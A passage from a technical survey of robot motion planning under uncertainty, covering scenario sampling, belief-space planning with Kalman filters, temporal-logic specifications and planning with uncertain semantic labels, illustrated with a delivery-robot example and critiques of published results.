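The main limitation for planning under perception uncertainty is that the tube bounds only noise in the motion. The theory assumes that the controller always knows the true state and that the map gives the exact positions of the obstacles. In the Go1 trials, the robot's position came from external motion-capture cameras, which a delivery robot in a corridor does not have.

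The induction proof can handle uncertain obstacles. If every static obstacle lies inside its shadow, and obstacles appear in the formula only as things to avoid, then a path that satisfies the formula with shadows in place of obstacles also satisfies the original formula. The planner can allocate one part of δ to the shadows and another to the tube, and enlarge the shadows by the tube's radius.

Suppose the delivery robot's motors add a tube of 5 cm at a risk of 0.001. This leaves a risk of 0.009 for the wall, which requires a margin of 0.473 m, so the planned stopping point can be at most 5.0 − 0.473 − 0.05 = 4.477 m. To be sure of passing 4.4 m and reaching the bay, the robot must also aim for at least 4.45 m. The strip of acceptable stopping points therefore narrows from 13 cm to less than 3 cm. With a tube of 7 cm, it disappears.

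Uncertainty about the robot's own position is harder to add because feedback steers the estimated position back to the path, while the true position differs from the estimate by the estimation error. The planner needs a second tube that bounds this error for the entire mission, with its own share of δ. Feedback does not reduce a constant localisation bias.

### Sampling possible worlds

Scenario methods draw N random versions of the uncertain world, called scenarios, and search for one plan that works in all of them, without using margins or tubes. Each scenario fixes the wall's position for the whole mission, so errors that persist over time need no special treatment. The planner must be able to sample from the distribution but doesn't need a formula for it.

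The number of samples determines the guarantee. For a convex problem with n decision variables,

N ≥ (2/ε)(log(1/β) + n)

scenarios ensure that the plan's failure probability is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β. The confidence is necessary because the samples may happen to miss the dangerous cases. For ε = 0.001, β = 0.01 and a single decision variable, the formula gives 11,211 scenarios, as Choi, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization*, calculate. The delivery robot has 20 inputs to choose. It needs 4,922 scenarios for ε = 0.01, 49,211 for 0.001 and about 49 million for one in a million, and every scenario adds its own constraints to the optimisation problem. A Gaussian margin is only about a third larger at 0.001 than at 0.01, and about twice as large at one in a million, with no increase in the size of the problem.

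Raising the confidence, by contrast, requires relatively few extra scenarios. Lowering β from 0.01 to one in a million increases the number from 4,922 to 6,764. This is worthwhile because the probability that the mission fails, including the chance of unlucky samples, can be as high as ε + β. With both at 0.01, a nominal 1% guarantee is therefore only a 2% guarantee.

Requiring success in every scenario also makes plans cautious. Among 4,922 sampled walls, the nearest is typically at about 4.27 m, so the delivery robot again fails to reach the bay. The true risk at that point is roughly 0.01%, far below the permitted 1%. Methods that discard the worst scenarios in a controlled way can make plans less cautious.

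Obstacles make the problem non-convex, and the formula above no longer applies. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) uses a version of the theory that counts support scenarios, those whose removal would change the plan. A sampled pedestrian path that the robot would have avoided anyway does not count. With k support scenarios, the bound on the failure probability is

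ε(k) = 1 − [β / (N · C(N, k))]^(1/(N − k))

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k scenarios from N. For a 1% bound with 99% confidence, a plan with one support scenario needs about 2,000 samples, and a plan with five needs about 5,100. The planner learns k only after solving the problem, so it has to limit k in advance or be ready to draw more samples.

Choi and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed for very small risks by tightening the constraints. In their example, 1,359 scenarios replace 11,211. In effect, the method draws enough samples for a risk of about 0.8% and uses the known rate at which the distribution's tail falls off to extrapolate to 0.1%. The guarantee is weaker than that of the ordinary scenario approach because it holds only in the limit as the permitted risk approaches zero, and it depends on an assumption about the tail that the ordinary approach does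 not need. The method also requires constraints that are convex in the plan, so it cannot handle obstacles unless the planner has already chosen which side of each one to pass.

Sample average approximation instead lets the plan fail in a share δ of the scenarios. Ovalle, Mazzadi and colleagues (2025), in *Event Constrained Programming*, describe the usual encoding, in which each scenario has a yes/no variable that records whether the plan succeeds there. The logic inside the probability can contain "or", so a robot between two possible positions of a thin pole may pass on whichever side is free in each scenario. But the solver must choose the scenarios in which the plan may fail, and the number of yes/no variables grows quickly. If the formula needs 600 of them for one scenario and each scenario may use a different side of an obstacle, 1,000 scenarios need about 600,000. Ono and Williams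 also object that with any finite number of samples, the plan from Particle Control, a planner of this type, may violate the original chance constraint, although its solution approaches the true optimum as the number of samples grows.

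## How does a planner decide when to gather more information?

A planner that treats sensor accuracy as fixed can respond to uncertainty only by keeping the robot farther from obstacles. Many robots can also reduce the uncertainty. An underwater vehicle can surface for a satellite fix, a drone can climb above the rooftops, and the delivery robot can measure the wall a second time. These actions take time and energy, so the planner has to weigh them against the extra space the robot could then safely use. Belief-space planning does this by predicting, for each candidate path, where the robot will be and how accurate its estimates will be. The planner then checks whether these predicted beliefs satisfy the specification.

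### How a measurement changes the belief

For linear motion with Gaussian noise, the Kalman filter computes the belief exactly. It alternates between prediction and update. When the robot moves, the prediction step shifts the mean μ and adds the new noise to the covariance matrix Σ:

μ̄ = Aμ + Bu

Σ̄ = AΣAᵀ + Q

Here u is the control input, A and B describe the robot's motion, Q is the covariance of the disturbances, and the bars mark values before the next measurement. The sensor then returns y = Hx + noise, where H describes which parts of the state it measures and V is the covariance of its noise. The update step is simplest in terms of the precision P, which is the inverse of the covariance:

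P = P̄ + HᵀV⁻¹H

μ = μ̄ + K(y − Hμ̄), with K = P⁻¹HᵀV⁻¹

The precision of the new measurement adds to the existing precision. The term y − Hμ̄ is the difference between the actual measurement and the expected one, and the gain K determines how far this difference moves the estimate.

For a single quantity, the precision is 1/σ². The delivery robot's estimate of the wall has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, so its precision is 25 per square metre. A second, independent measurement of equal quality adds another 25, which reduces the standard deviation to 1/√50, or 0.141 m. If the estimate stays at 5.0 m, the furthest permitted point at a risk of 1% moves from 4.535 m to 4.67 m. A third such measurement would add only another 6 cm. These gains require the measurements to be independent. If a miscalibrated camera makes the same error both times, the filter still doubles its calculated precision,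 but the estimate is no better.

The measurements y affect the mean of the estimate but do not appear in the equation for its precision, so a planner can calculate how accurate the estimate will be before the sensors report anything.

### The light-dark domain

*Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations* (Platt, Tedrake and colleagues, 2010) is the source of the standard test problem for planners that decide when to gather information. A robot moving in two dimensions has to reach a goal at the origin, but it can measure its position well only where there is light. The variance of the measurement noise is ½(5 − x)², where x is the horizontal coordinate. The variance is 12.5 at the goal and 0.125 at x = 4.5, so one measurement there adds as much precision as a hundred at the goal.

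The robot's initial estimate was (2, 2), with a variance of 5 in each direction. The cost function penalised movement and final uncertainty. The plan took the robot away from the goal to x = 5, kept it there for a while, and then brought it back. In the simulation, the robot actually started at (2.5, 0), so its first movements were wrong. It corrected the error as it entered the light and then drove almost straight to the goal.

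To compute such a plan, Platt and colleagues assumed that every future measurement will equal its most likely value, which for a Gaussian belief is the predicted one, Hμ̄. Under this maximum-likelihood-observation assumption, the surprise is zero, so the mean follows the motion equation and each sequence of inputs leads to exactly one sequence of beliefs. Ordinary trajectory optimisers can then handle the problem. Without the assumption, a planner would have to consider a different future for every possible measurement.

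### What the predicted belief leaves out

Real measurements differ from their predicted values, and these differences shift the estimate. Before the delivery robot takes its second measurement of the wall, the planner can calculate that the new estimate will have a standard deviation of 0.141 m, but not what its mean will be. At that point, the future mean is itself a Gaussian variable, centred on 5.0 m with a standard deviation that is also 0.141 m.

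Suppose the planner fixes the stopping point at 4.67 m and the robot drives there regardless of the second measurement. The robot then has a 5% probability of touching the wall, five times the permitted risk, because a measurement that does not influence the motion cannot make it safer. If the robot instead stops 0.33 m short of its updated estimate of the wall's position, the probability is 1%, as planned.

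Bry and Roy (2011), in *Rapidly-exploring Random Belief Trees for Motion Planning Under Uncertainty*, give the general rule. The spread of the robot's true position around the planned path, seen from the start, is Σ + Λ. Σ is the covariance of the estimation error, which the Kalman filter supplies, and Λ is the covariance of the estimate around the planned path. At each step,

Λ_new = (A − BK_c) Λ_old (A − BK_c)ᵀ + (Σ̄ − Σ)

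where K_c is the gain of a feedback controller that steers the estimated position back to the path. The last term is the amount by which the measurement reduces the filter's covariance. A measurement therefore does not reduce the total spread at the moment it arrives. It converts unknown error into known error, which the controller can then remove.

For example, suppose a robot on a line has a position standard deviation of 0.2 m and takes one measurement with the same standard deviation. Σ falls from 0.04 to 0.02 m², Λ rises from zero to 0.02 m², and the total standard deviation stays at 0.2 m. If the controller then halves the estimated deviation at every step and there is no new noise, the total standard deviation falls to 0.158 m after one step and 0.146 m after two.

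A vehicle that cannot turn sharply needs time for these corrections. Bry and Roy simulated one that could measure its position only near the corners of obstacles. Based on the filter's covariance alone, the uncertainty fell sharply as soon as measurements began, and the planned path appeared safe. In simulated runs, however, many vehicles were still returning to the path when they reached the next obstacle. The sum Σ + Λ correctly predicted the collisions.

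A planner that uses only the filter's covariance can underestimate the risk of collision, especially when it expects an accurate measurement. Suppose a landmark cuts the standard deviation of a robot's position from 0.4 m to 0.1 m, and the robot then passes a wall before it has corrected its course. At δ = 0.01, the planner sets a margin of 0.23 m, but the true probability of contact is 28%.

Feedback does not help if the task leaves the robot no room to adjust. Suppose the delivery robot's loading bay began at 4.6 m instead of 4.4 m. With one measurement the limit is 4.535 m, so no plan exists. A planner that assumes a second measurement will match its prediction calculates a new limit of 4.67 m and reports the task as feasible. But the robot can enter the bay with at most a 1% risk only if its new estimate of the wall's position is at least 4.93 m, which happens in 69% of runs. In the other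 31%, it has to measure again or give up.

### Searching for a path through beliefs

Ordinary path search keeps only the lowest-cost path to each place, which no longer works when later safety depends on the robot's earlier measurements. Bry and Roy give an example with two paths to the same point, one direct and one that makes a detour to take measurements. The detour has a higher cost up to that point, but it lets the robot pass closer to obstacles afterwards, which may lower the total cost. The search must therefore keep both paths, and it may discard a path only if another is better in cost, Σ and Λ. The algorithm also ignores very small improvements, because circling near a landmark keeps reducing the uncertainty slightly and the search could otherwise extend such loops forever.

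A temporal specification adds another variable, the robot's progress through the task. Planners usually track this with an automaton, a finite graph whose nodes record which parts of the formula the robot has dealt with. The planner then searches over combinations of position, uncertainty and automaton node.

Vasile, Leahy and colleagues (2016), in *Control in Belief Space with Temporal Logic Specifications*, write requirements on uncertainty directly into the formula. In their Gaussian distribution temporal logic, a predicate is any condition f(μ, Σ) ≤ 0 on the mean and covariance. An example is "go to region A and reduce the variance below 0.1 m²". Their planner works in four steps:

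1. It samples positions at random and designs a feedback controller for each one. The controller holds the robot there until the belief settles into a small region around a known mean and covariance.
2. It connects nearby positions. Because the belief always settles before the robot moves on, the planner can treat each connection separately and ignore how the robot arrived.
3. It simulates each connection many times with random noise and records how the automaton's node changes.
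4. It uses dynamic programming to choose, for every combination of position and automaton node, the next connection that gives the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

The simulated runs include random measurements, so the planner does not need the maximum-likelihood-observation assumption. However, it estimates the satisfaction probability from samples and does not prove a bound on it.

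Vasile and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot in an area of about 4 m by 3.5 m. Four fixed cameras located the robot, and its position estimate was better where more cameras could see it. The specification required the robot to travel back and forth between two regions indefinitely, use a prescribed corridor in each direction and avoid an obstacle. It also capped the total variance at 0.9, and at 0.6 inside the corridors. The planner took 33 seconds, and the robot met the specification in all 24 cycles over nine trials. Even if the cycles were independent, this result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 12% per cycle.

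The obstacle predicate in this experiment's formula applies only to the estimated position, so an estimate just outside the obstacle counts as safe as long as the variance stays below the cap. The formula therefore does not limit the probability of a collision. The logic can express a proper chance constraint, but the user has to write f so that it combines the mean and the covariance into a margin.

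Leahy, Cristofalo and colleagues later replaced the fixed cameras with flying ones in *Control in belief space with temporal logic specifications using vision-based localization* (2019). Two quadrotors mapped the environment, and another then tracked the ground robot while it carried out its task. All ten trials succeeded, which shows that the complete system works, but with so few trials the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26% (the one-sided 95% confidence bound).

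### Guiding the search

Da Silva, Kurtz and Lin split the search between two programs in *Active Perception and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications*. A model checker finds a sequence of regions in belief space that satisfies the logical formula, and a random tree search then looks for a motion that passes through them in that order. If it finds none, the algorithm excludes that sequence and the model checker finds another. To include sensing, the tree search first steers towards a chosen point and then adjusts the motion to reduce the covariance.

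In one simulated example, a quadrotor had to photograph the tops of two power poles, keep away from the power line and return to its charger. It could locate itself precisely by camera when it was above the line, but had only satellite positioning elsewhere. The planned path approached the line from high above, so that the camera could reduce the uncertainty in the quadrotor's position before it came close to the poles.

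This method uses the maximum-likelihood-observation assumption, so a failed search proves less. Da Silva and colleagues show that if no motion follows a given order of regions under the assumption, the probability that one exists under the true belief dynamics is below 0.5. The set of starting states from which the order works is convex. If it does not contain the mean of the initial belief, a straight line separates the two, and less than half of the probability lies on the set's side. They then apply the same bound to the whole task, which does not follow, because two orders could each work with a probability of 40% from different starting states, so that at least one works with a probability of 80%.

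In *Planning with SiMBA*, Ho, Sunberg and Lahijanian (2022) plan with the total spread Σ + Λ instead. Their planner chooses a sequence of subtasks from the automaton, quickly finds a rough path with a simplified model of the robot, and then concentrates the search for the real motion around that path. The simplified model moves in straight lines at full speed but keeps the equations for the covariances, so the rough path already includes the detours for sensing.

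The planner was tested on a simulated underwater vehicle that can measure its position well only near the surface. The table gives the share of 100 attempts in which each version of the planner found a plan within two minutes.

| Task, always avoiding obstacles | No rough path | Rough path without uncertainty | Rough path with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reach A, then surface | 66% | 89% | 95% |
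| Reach A and B in any order, surfacing afterwards | 63% | 81% | 92% |
| Reach A, then surface, twice | 14% | 39% | 73% |
| Reach A and B and surface, twice | 4% | 32% | 54% |

An earlier type of planner, which divides the space into a fixed grid of regions, found no plans. Including uncertainty in the rough path helped most on the long tasks, but even the best version failed in almost half of its attempts at the hardest one.

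In another simulated task, a drone had to collect a parcel and deliver it between buildings. It received satellite positioning only above the rooftops, and the specification prohibited flying that high with the parcel. The planner therefore sent the drone up first, to get a position estimate accurate enough for both the pickup and the delivery. A rule that triggered a measurement whenever the uncertainty became too large would have reacted too late, when the drone was already carrying the parcel and was not allowed to climb.

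Ho and colleagues also point out that greater uncertainty can make a plan look safer when the obstacle is small. Suppose a planned position on a line coincides with the expected centre of a pole 10 cm wide. With a standard deviation of 5 cm, the probability of hitting the pole is 68%. With 50 cm it is 8%, so a planner that minimised this probability would avoid taking measurements. Ho and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. Chance constraints on half-planes do not have this problem when the permitted risk is below one half, because their margin then grows with the standard deviation.

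Their guarantee is at the predicate level. *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (2026) keeps the same two covariances and assigns each constraint its own share of the risk. Feedback makes the control input random, with covariance K_cΛK_cᵀ, so the planner can also require the input to stay within the motors' limits with a chosen probability.

### Robustness as a reason to measure

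A chance constraint does not reward a planner for reducing uncertainty once the risk is below δ. Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023) instead maximise the robustness of a risk STL formula over beliefs in *Risk-aware Spatio-temporal Logic Planning in Gaussian Belief Spaces*. They explain that the robustness of a risk predicate grows as uncertainty falls, so the optimiser favours plans that yield good measurements, even if the formula does not refer to them.

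For the delivery robot, the robustness of the whole task is the smaller of two distances, from the edge of the bay to the stopping point and from the stopping point to the risk limit. With one measurement, the best value is 6.7 cm, reached by stopping halfway between the edge at 4.4 m and the limit at 4.535 m. A second measurement that returns the expected value raises it to 13.6 cm. Whether this gain justifies a detour depends on how heavily the planner penalises control effort. With a weight of 0.01 on the sum of squared inputs, which Han and colleagues use, the extra 6.8 cm justifies up to 6.8 units of extra effort. Driving 4.5 m in 20 equal steps takes only about one unit, so the optimiser would accept a long detour. With a weight of 1, the robot would hardly ever make a detour.

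Vahs, Pek and Tumova find trajectories with gradient-based optimisation, which improves an initial path in small steps. This method can stop at a poor local optimum or fail to find a feasible plan. If the initial path is far from any light, small changes to it may bring too little benefit to lead the optimiser towards one.

### Why precision makes the problem convex

Han and colleagues showed in October 2026 that, for linear robots and certain sensors, a mixed-integer convex program can find the global optimum. The main step is to describe the belief by its precision instead of its covariance.

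The risk predicate contains a margin proportional to the standard deviation, so whether the constraint is convex depends on whether uncertainty is expressed as variance or as precision, the inverse of variance. Consider two beliefs with standard deviations of 0.2 m and 0.1 m. If the constraint is convex, the standard deviation at their midpoint cannot exceed the average, 0.15 m. The variances are 0.04 and 0.01 m², and their midpoint of 0.025 m² gives a standard deviation of 0.158 m, so the constraint is not convex in the variance. The precisions are 25 and 100 m⁻², and their midpoint of 62.5 m⁻² gives a standard deviation of 0.126 m, which is below the average. The constraint is convex in the precision whenever the permitted risk is below one half.

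The belief update also needs changing, because a nonlinear equation does not define a convex set. For a robot on a line that keeps its position when the input is zero, the exact update is

P_new = 1/(1/P_old + Q) + I(μ̄)

where I(μ̄) is the precision that a measurement at the predicted position adds. Han and colleagues replace the equals sign with "at most". The solver may then use any positive precision up to the true one, as if the robot had learned less than it really had. The first term on the right is a concave function of P_old. If I is also concave, for example a dome of good measurements around a lamp, the inequality defines a convex set. For several lamps, a yes/no variable for each lamp and time step selects which dome applies.

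The same change works in more dimensions, where "at most" means that the precision is no higher in any direction. But the solver could now return a precision lower than the one its inputs really produce, so Han and colleagues have to show that this freedom does not change the best plan. Take any inputs that the solver finds, and apply the exact update to them. The proof that the exact precision never falls below the solver's precision goes by induction:

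- At the start, both precisions are equal.
- Suppose the exact precision is at least as high as the solver's at some step. The robot then moves, which adds the same noise to both beliefs and preserves their order.
- The inputs are the same, so the predicted positions are the same and the next measurement adds the same precision to both. The exact value is still at least as high, because the solver may lower its own value but not raise it.

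For example, suppose Q = 0.01 m² and each measurement adds 25 to the precision. An initial precision of 25 then becomes 45 after one step. If the solver uses 40 instead of 45, the precision after the next step can be at most 53.6, while the exact value is 56.0.

A higher precision gives smaller margins, so every predicate has at least the robustness that the solver calculated. "And", "or" and the temporal operators take minima and maxima, which preserve this order, so the whole formula also has at least the calculated robustness. Conversely, every plan that satisfies the exact update also satisfies the inequality. Both problems therefore allow the same inputs with the same robustness, so they have the same best inputs. The proof requires that more precision never makes a predicate harder to satisfy. It would not hold for a task that requires high uncertainty, such as keeping an observer's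 estimate poor.

### What the October 2026 results show

Han and colleagues adapted two tasks from Vahs, Pek and Tumova and solved them with both methods. They ran the gradient method from eight initial paths and reported its best result.

| | Reach-avoid, convex program | Reach-avoid, gradient method | Cautious motion, convex program | Cautious motion, gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 83.0 s | 170.1 s | 5.6 s | 204.1 s |
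| Robustness | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.0047 | −0.057 (no feasible plan) |

In the reach-avoid task, the gap between two obstacles was too narrow for the robot's initial uncertainty, so the robot first went to a lamp. It then passed through the gap and continued to a small, distant goal next to another lamp, although a larger goal was closer. In the cautious-motion task, the robot had to stay in its starting region and move slowly until its uncertainty fell below a threshold. It moved slowly towards the brighter part of that region for the first 12 steps. At step 13 its uncertainty fell below the threshold, and it sped up towards the goal.

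The gradient method's failure in the second task depends on its initial paths. Tumova and colleagues show a trajectory from the 2023 method that satisfies a very similar specification, so a better starting point might have helped. The convex program's real advantage is that it doesn't need a good starting point. The robustness of 0.0047 is harder to interpret, because the formula takes the minimum of a distance, a speed and a variance, which have different units.

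The proof of global optimality assumes that every measurement equals its prediction. It guarantees that the predicted sequence of beliefs satisfies the formula, with each risk predicate at its permitted level. It does not guarantee that the robot's actual beliefs will do so, or bound the probability that a whole run succeeds. The program also returns a fixed sequence of inputs. A robot that executed them without correction would gain nothing from its detour to the lamp, since the measurements there would not affect its motion. The planner also calculates the measurement noise at the predicted position, so a robot that has drifted off course may pass farther from the lamp and learn less than predicted.

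The experiments do not show how much this matters, because no run contained a measurement that differed from its prediction. The robot was a simulated point moving in a plane, with inputs that set its velocity directly and an exact map of the obstacles and lamps. To check each plan, Han and colleagues ran its inputs through the same belief equations, again with the predicted measurements. The comparison is therefore a good test only of the two optimisers.

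A planner could instead use Σ + Λ in the margins, as Ho and colleagues do, and assume a feedback controller. The guarantee would then cover the estimate's movements, but the planning problem would probably no longer be convex. Each measurement increases Λ by the amount it reduces the filter's covariance, and a bound on that amount is generally not convex in the precision.

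## How does a robot plan when it is unsure what the objects are?

A hospital delivery robot's lidar can locate a doorway to within a few centimetres without showing whether the room behind it is the pharmacy or an isolation room. Gaussian beliefs describe errors in distance, so they cannot represent this uncertainty. A semantic map therefore stores a discrete probability distribution over possible labels for each region or object, often with a Gaussian distribution for its position. An image classifier typically supplies the label probabilities. Whether the predicate "the robot is in the pharmacy" is true then depends on the room's label as well as the robot's position relative to the room.

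Much research does not address this problem. *PlatoLTL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train agents to carry out LTL tasks, assumes that the labels are correct, as does most work in its field.

### From the task to an automaton

Take the task "reach the pharmacy, then the ward, and never enter the isolation room". Many planners for uncertain labels accept only co-safe LTL, the part of LTL in which a finite run is enough to establish that a formula holds. "Always" falls outside it, because no finite run can prove that the robot will never enter the isolation room. The prohibition therefore has to end with the delivery:

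¬isolation U (pharmacy ∧ (¬isolation U ward))

Standard software translates any co-safe formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which moves from one state to the next according to the label it reads. The automaton for this task has four states. In state 0 the robot still has to reach the pharmacy, and in state 1 it has been there and still has to reach the ward.

| Current state | Pharmacy | Ward | Isolation room | Any other room |
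|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | failed | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | done | failed | 1 |
| done | done | done | done | done |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

The first row shows that a robot that passes through the ward too early loses nothing but time.

### Combining the automaton with the map

The planner next forms the product of the map and the automaton. Each product state is a pair (x, s) of a region x and an automaton state s, so 30 regions and four automaton states give 120 pairs. If all labels are certain, the planner only has to find a shortest path to any pair that contains "done".

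With uncertain labels, one movement can lead to several automaton states. Taheri and Aksaray (2025), in *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, give each edge of the product the probability

p((x, s) → (x′, s′)) = Σ p_L(x′, l)

where p_L(x′, l) is the probability that region x′ has label l, and the sum covers all labels that take the automaton from s to s′.

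Suppose room A is the pharmacy with probability 0.9 and the isolation room with probability 0.1, and room B is independently the ward with probability 0.95 and a storeroom with probability 0.05. A robot visits A and then B without identifying either room. Its position is known exactly, but its progress on the task is uncertain: it has finished with probability 0.855, still needs to visit the ward with probability 0.045, and has failed with probability 0.1.

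A second visit to B would not help, because if B was a storeroom on the first visit, it will still be one on the second. But a planner that applies the edge probabilities at every step redraws B's label on each visit, so it calculates a success probability of 0.898 after the second visit. To avoid this error, the planner has to treat the labels as a fixed but hidden part of the state.

### Looking again

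A robot can also look at a room before it enters. Suppose the probability that room A is the pharmacy is 0.9, and a detector recognises a pharmacy in 90% of cases but also reports one in 10% of cases where there is none. If the detector reports a pharmacy, Bayes' rule gives

0.9 × 0.9 / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.81 / 0.82 = 0.988

A negative result lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. The calculation is simpler in odds. A positive result multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, here from 9:1 to 81:1, and a negative result divides them by 9.

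As with repeated distance measurements, the gain is real only if the errors are independent. If poor lighting caused the first mistake, a second picture from the same spot will probably repeat it. *Sampling-based Task and Kinodynamic Motion Planning under Semantic Uncertainty* (Ho, Sunberg and Lahijanian, 2026) therefore lets only the first observation from each viewing region change the belief. Under this model, the belief of a robot that stays where it is remains at 0.9 however many pictures it takes, so the robot has to move to another viewing region to learn more.

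### Thresholds on labels

One way to plan with such beliefs is to turn them back into true-or-false predicates. Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues (2020), in *Perception-based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps*, do this for teams of robots among static landmarks whose positions and classes are both uncertain. Their predicate "robot j is near an object of class c" is true if

max over landmarks i of Pr(distance to i ≤ r) × dᵢ(c) ≥ 1 − δ

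where dᵢ(c) is the probability that landmark i belongs to class c. If a drone is within range of a landmark with probability 0.95 and the landmark is a person with probability 0.9, the product is 0.855. The drone has reached a person at δ = 0.2, but not at δ = 0.1. Another predicate requires the robots to locate a landmark with a given precision.

These are predicate-level guarantees, which Kantaros and colleagues prefer because users can set a different δ for each part of a task. In one of their missions, a robot must find a resource centre and then an injured person, each with 90% probability. The union bound then guarantees only an 80% probability of getting both right.

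The avoidance formula is much weaker than it looks. The drone must reach a person and stay away from poles until then, and the specification writes "stay away" as the negation of "near a pole" with δ = 0.2. "Near a pole" is true only if its probability is at least 80%, so the negation allows the drone to fly where it has a 79% probability of being within 20 cm of a pole. To keep that probability below 20% for each pole, the user has to set δ = 0.8 in the negated predicate. Because the predicate uses the maximum probability over individual poles, the probability of being near at least one of several possible poles can still exceed the limit when each pole is below it.

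The planner grows a random tree whose nodes combine the robots' positions, the map and the automaton state. Along each branch, it predicts how measurements will shrink the covariances of the objects' positions, as in Gaussian belief planning. It keeps the objects' estimated positions and class probabilities fixed. The robots then execute the best path found and update the map from their cameras. They replan only if the updated map no longer permits the next planned change of automaton state.

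In the scaling tests, simulated teams had a search-and-rescue task with seven subtasks and a 48-state automaton. The table shows the time to the first valid plan with 30 landmarks, for two lengths of the planner's time step.

| Robots | Steps of 0.1 s | Steps of 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 min | 0.2 min |
| 5 | 2.7 min | 0.6 min |
| 20 | 10.3 min | 2.7 min |
| 100 | 38.4 min | 20.6 min |

Planning for a hundred robots is impressive, and it depends on steering the random search towards landmarks that advance the automaton. With uniform sampling, the planner found no solution to these problems within three hours. The planning times are weaker evidence of how well the planner handles uncertain labels, because the subtasks referred to specific landmarks by number and tested only their positions. Class probabilities affected only one rule, which required the robots to keep away from one class.

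In a drone simulation that tested label errors, the initial map listed a pole as most likely a person, so the drone flew towards it. The simulated classifier recognised poles in 90% of cases and mistook a person for a pole in 2%. For an object with a 60% probability of being a person and a 40% probability of being a pole, one "pole" result would raise the probability of a pole to 97%. The drone corrected the label on approach, replanned five times during the mission and reached the real person. With an accurate initial map, it never had to replan. Average planning time for the whole mission rose from 1.0 s with one pole to 2.0 s with four. The experiments consist of individual simulated missions and do not measure how often a mission fails.

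Kantaros and colleagues prove that, if a plan exists, the probability that the tree search finds one approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, and the plan's cost approaches the optimum. The proof requires known walls, a finite set of control inputs, and measurements that depend linearly on landmark positions with Gaussian noise of known covariance. The scaling tests used distance sensors, whose measurements are nonlinear, so the planner relied on approximate covariances there. The theorem applies to one planning problem at a time, so it does not guarantee that a plan will still exist when the robots need a new one.

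### Rewards on the product automaton

Thresholds on labels discard information, just as they do in the perception software that Jha and colleagues criticised. Taheri and Aksaray therefore keep all label probabilities in the product. Their planner assigns a reward to every edge:

- −β for an ordinary step, where β is a positive constant
- −β/(1 − γ) for a step into the failed state, where γ < 1 is a discount factor
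- 0 for everything after the task is done or has failed

Value iteration then computes the best expected return U from every product state. It starts with a guess and repeatedly applies

U(s) = max over actions of Σ p(s → s′) [r(s, s′) + γU(s′)]

until the values settle. The penalty for failure equals the discounted cost of wandering for ever. A run that succeeds after n steps has a return of −β(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which is always better, so any policy with some chance of success beats any policy with none.

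Maximising this return means maximising the average of γⁿ, with failed runs counted as zero. This trades safety against time, so it is not a chance constraint. With γ = 0.99, a route that succeeds in five steps with probability 95% scores 0.903, higher than the 0.860 for a route that always succeeds in 15 steps.

Taheri and Aksaray remove this danger with an assumption about sensing. The robot reads the exact label of its own cell and of every cell within h steps, where h is at least 1, and plans again whenever a label changes the map. A second assumption is that a policy with some chance of success exists at every moment of the mission. They prove that the robot then always completes its task:

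- The best policy always has some chance of success, by the argument about returns.
- The robot never steps into the failed state, because it can read the next cell's label and a better action exists.
- The robot therefore either finishes or discovers a new label, and the map has only finitely many cells.

The argument relies heavily on the second assumption, which Taheri and Aksaray call mild. It fails if the hospital has no pharmacy, or if the only route there goes through the isolation room.

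The theorem also does not cover how long the robot takes. Value iteration redraws uncertain labels on each visit, which can send the robot the wrong way. Suppose a cell three steps to the left holds a parcel with probability 50%, and a cell five steps to the right certainly holds one. In the planner's model, walking to the left cell and waiting there until a parcel appears takes four steps on average, so the robot goes left. In reality, the robot reads the label from one cell away and either finishes after three steps in total or turns back and finishes after nine. Going left therefore takes six steps on average, compared with five for going right.

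Taheri and Aksaray compared their method with an earlier one by Guo and Zavlanos, which plans once before the mission. They also compared it with a version of the earlier method to which they had added map updates and replanning. The robot had to pick up and deliver an item on 500 random 6-by-6-cell maps.

| Method | Maps completed | Mean path length | Median path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Zavlanos | 139 | 6 | 6 |
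| Guo and Zavlanos with updates | 500 | 10.67 | 8.5 |
| Taheri and Aksaray | 500 | 9.75 | 9.0 |

Updating the map made the largest difference. Without updates, the robot succeeded only where its first guess was right, and otherwise waited for a label that would never appear. The new method's paths were 9% shorter on average than those of the older method with map updates, but its median path was slightly longer. The perfect score results from the set-up, because the researchers added a pick-up or delivery point to any map that lacked one.

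The advantage in computing time is clearer. The older product needs a separate copy of a cell for each possible label, while the new one stores the labels as edge probabilities. With 400 cells, all with uncertain labels, the new product had 3,200 states instead of 25,600, and value iteration took 0.8 s instead of 44 s. On a map of 2,500 cells with another task, each policy computation took 28 s, which is slow for a robot that may have to replan hundreds of times. Taheri and Aksaray also flew a small quadrotor, which read its labels from printed markers designed for reliable recognition. These flights show that the planner can run in real time, but they do not test it with a classifier that makes mistakes.

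### Planning for what the robot may learn

Neither planner works out in advance what the robot might learn from another look and how it would then act. The standard model for that is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has finite sets of states, actions and observations, and a function T(o, q′ | q, a) that gives the probability that action a in state q leads to state q′ and produces observation o. The robot sees only its actions and observations. After each step it updates its belief b by

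b′(q′) ∝ Σ b(q) T(o, q′ | q, a)

where the sum runs over all previous states q, and the results are scaled to add up to 1. The update for the pharmacy is the special case in which the hidden state never changes. A policy chooses an action for every belief, and the product with a task automaton adds the robot's progress to the hidden state.

Suppose one of two rooms is the pharmacy and the other is the isolation room, and the left one is the pharmacy with probability 0.9. The robot has the detector from before, with independent errors, and has to enter the right room. If it goes left at once, it succeeds with probability 0.9. A single look does not improve this, because even a negative result only makes the rooms equally likely and gives no reason to go right. After two looks, the robot should go right if both results are negative. Its success probability is then

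0.9 × (1 − 0.1²) + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.972

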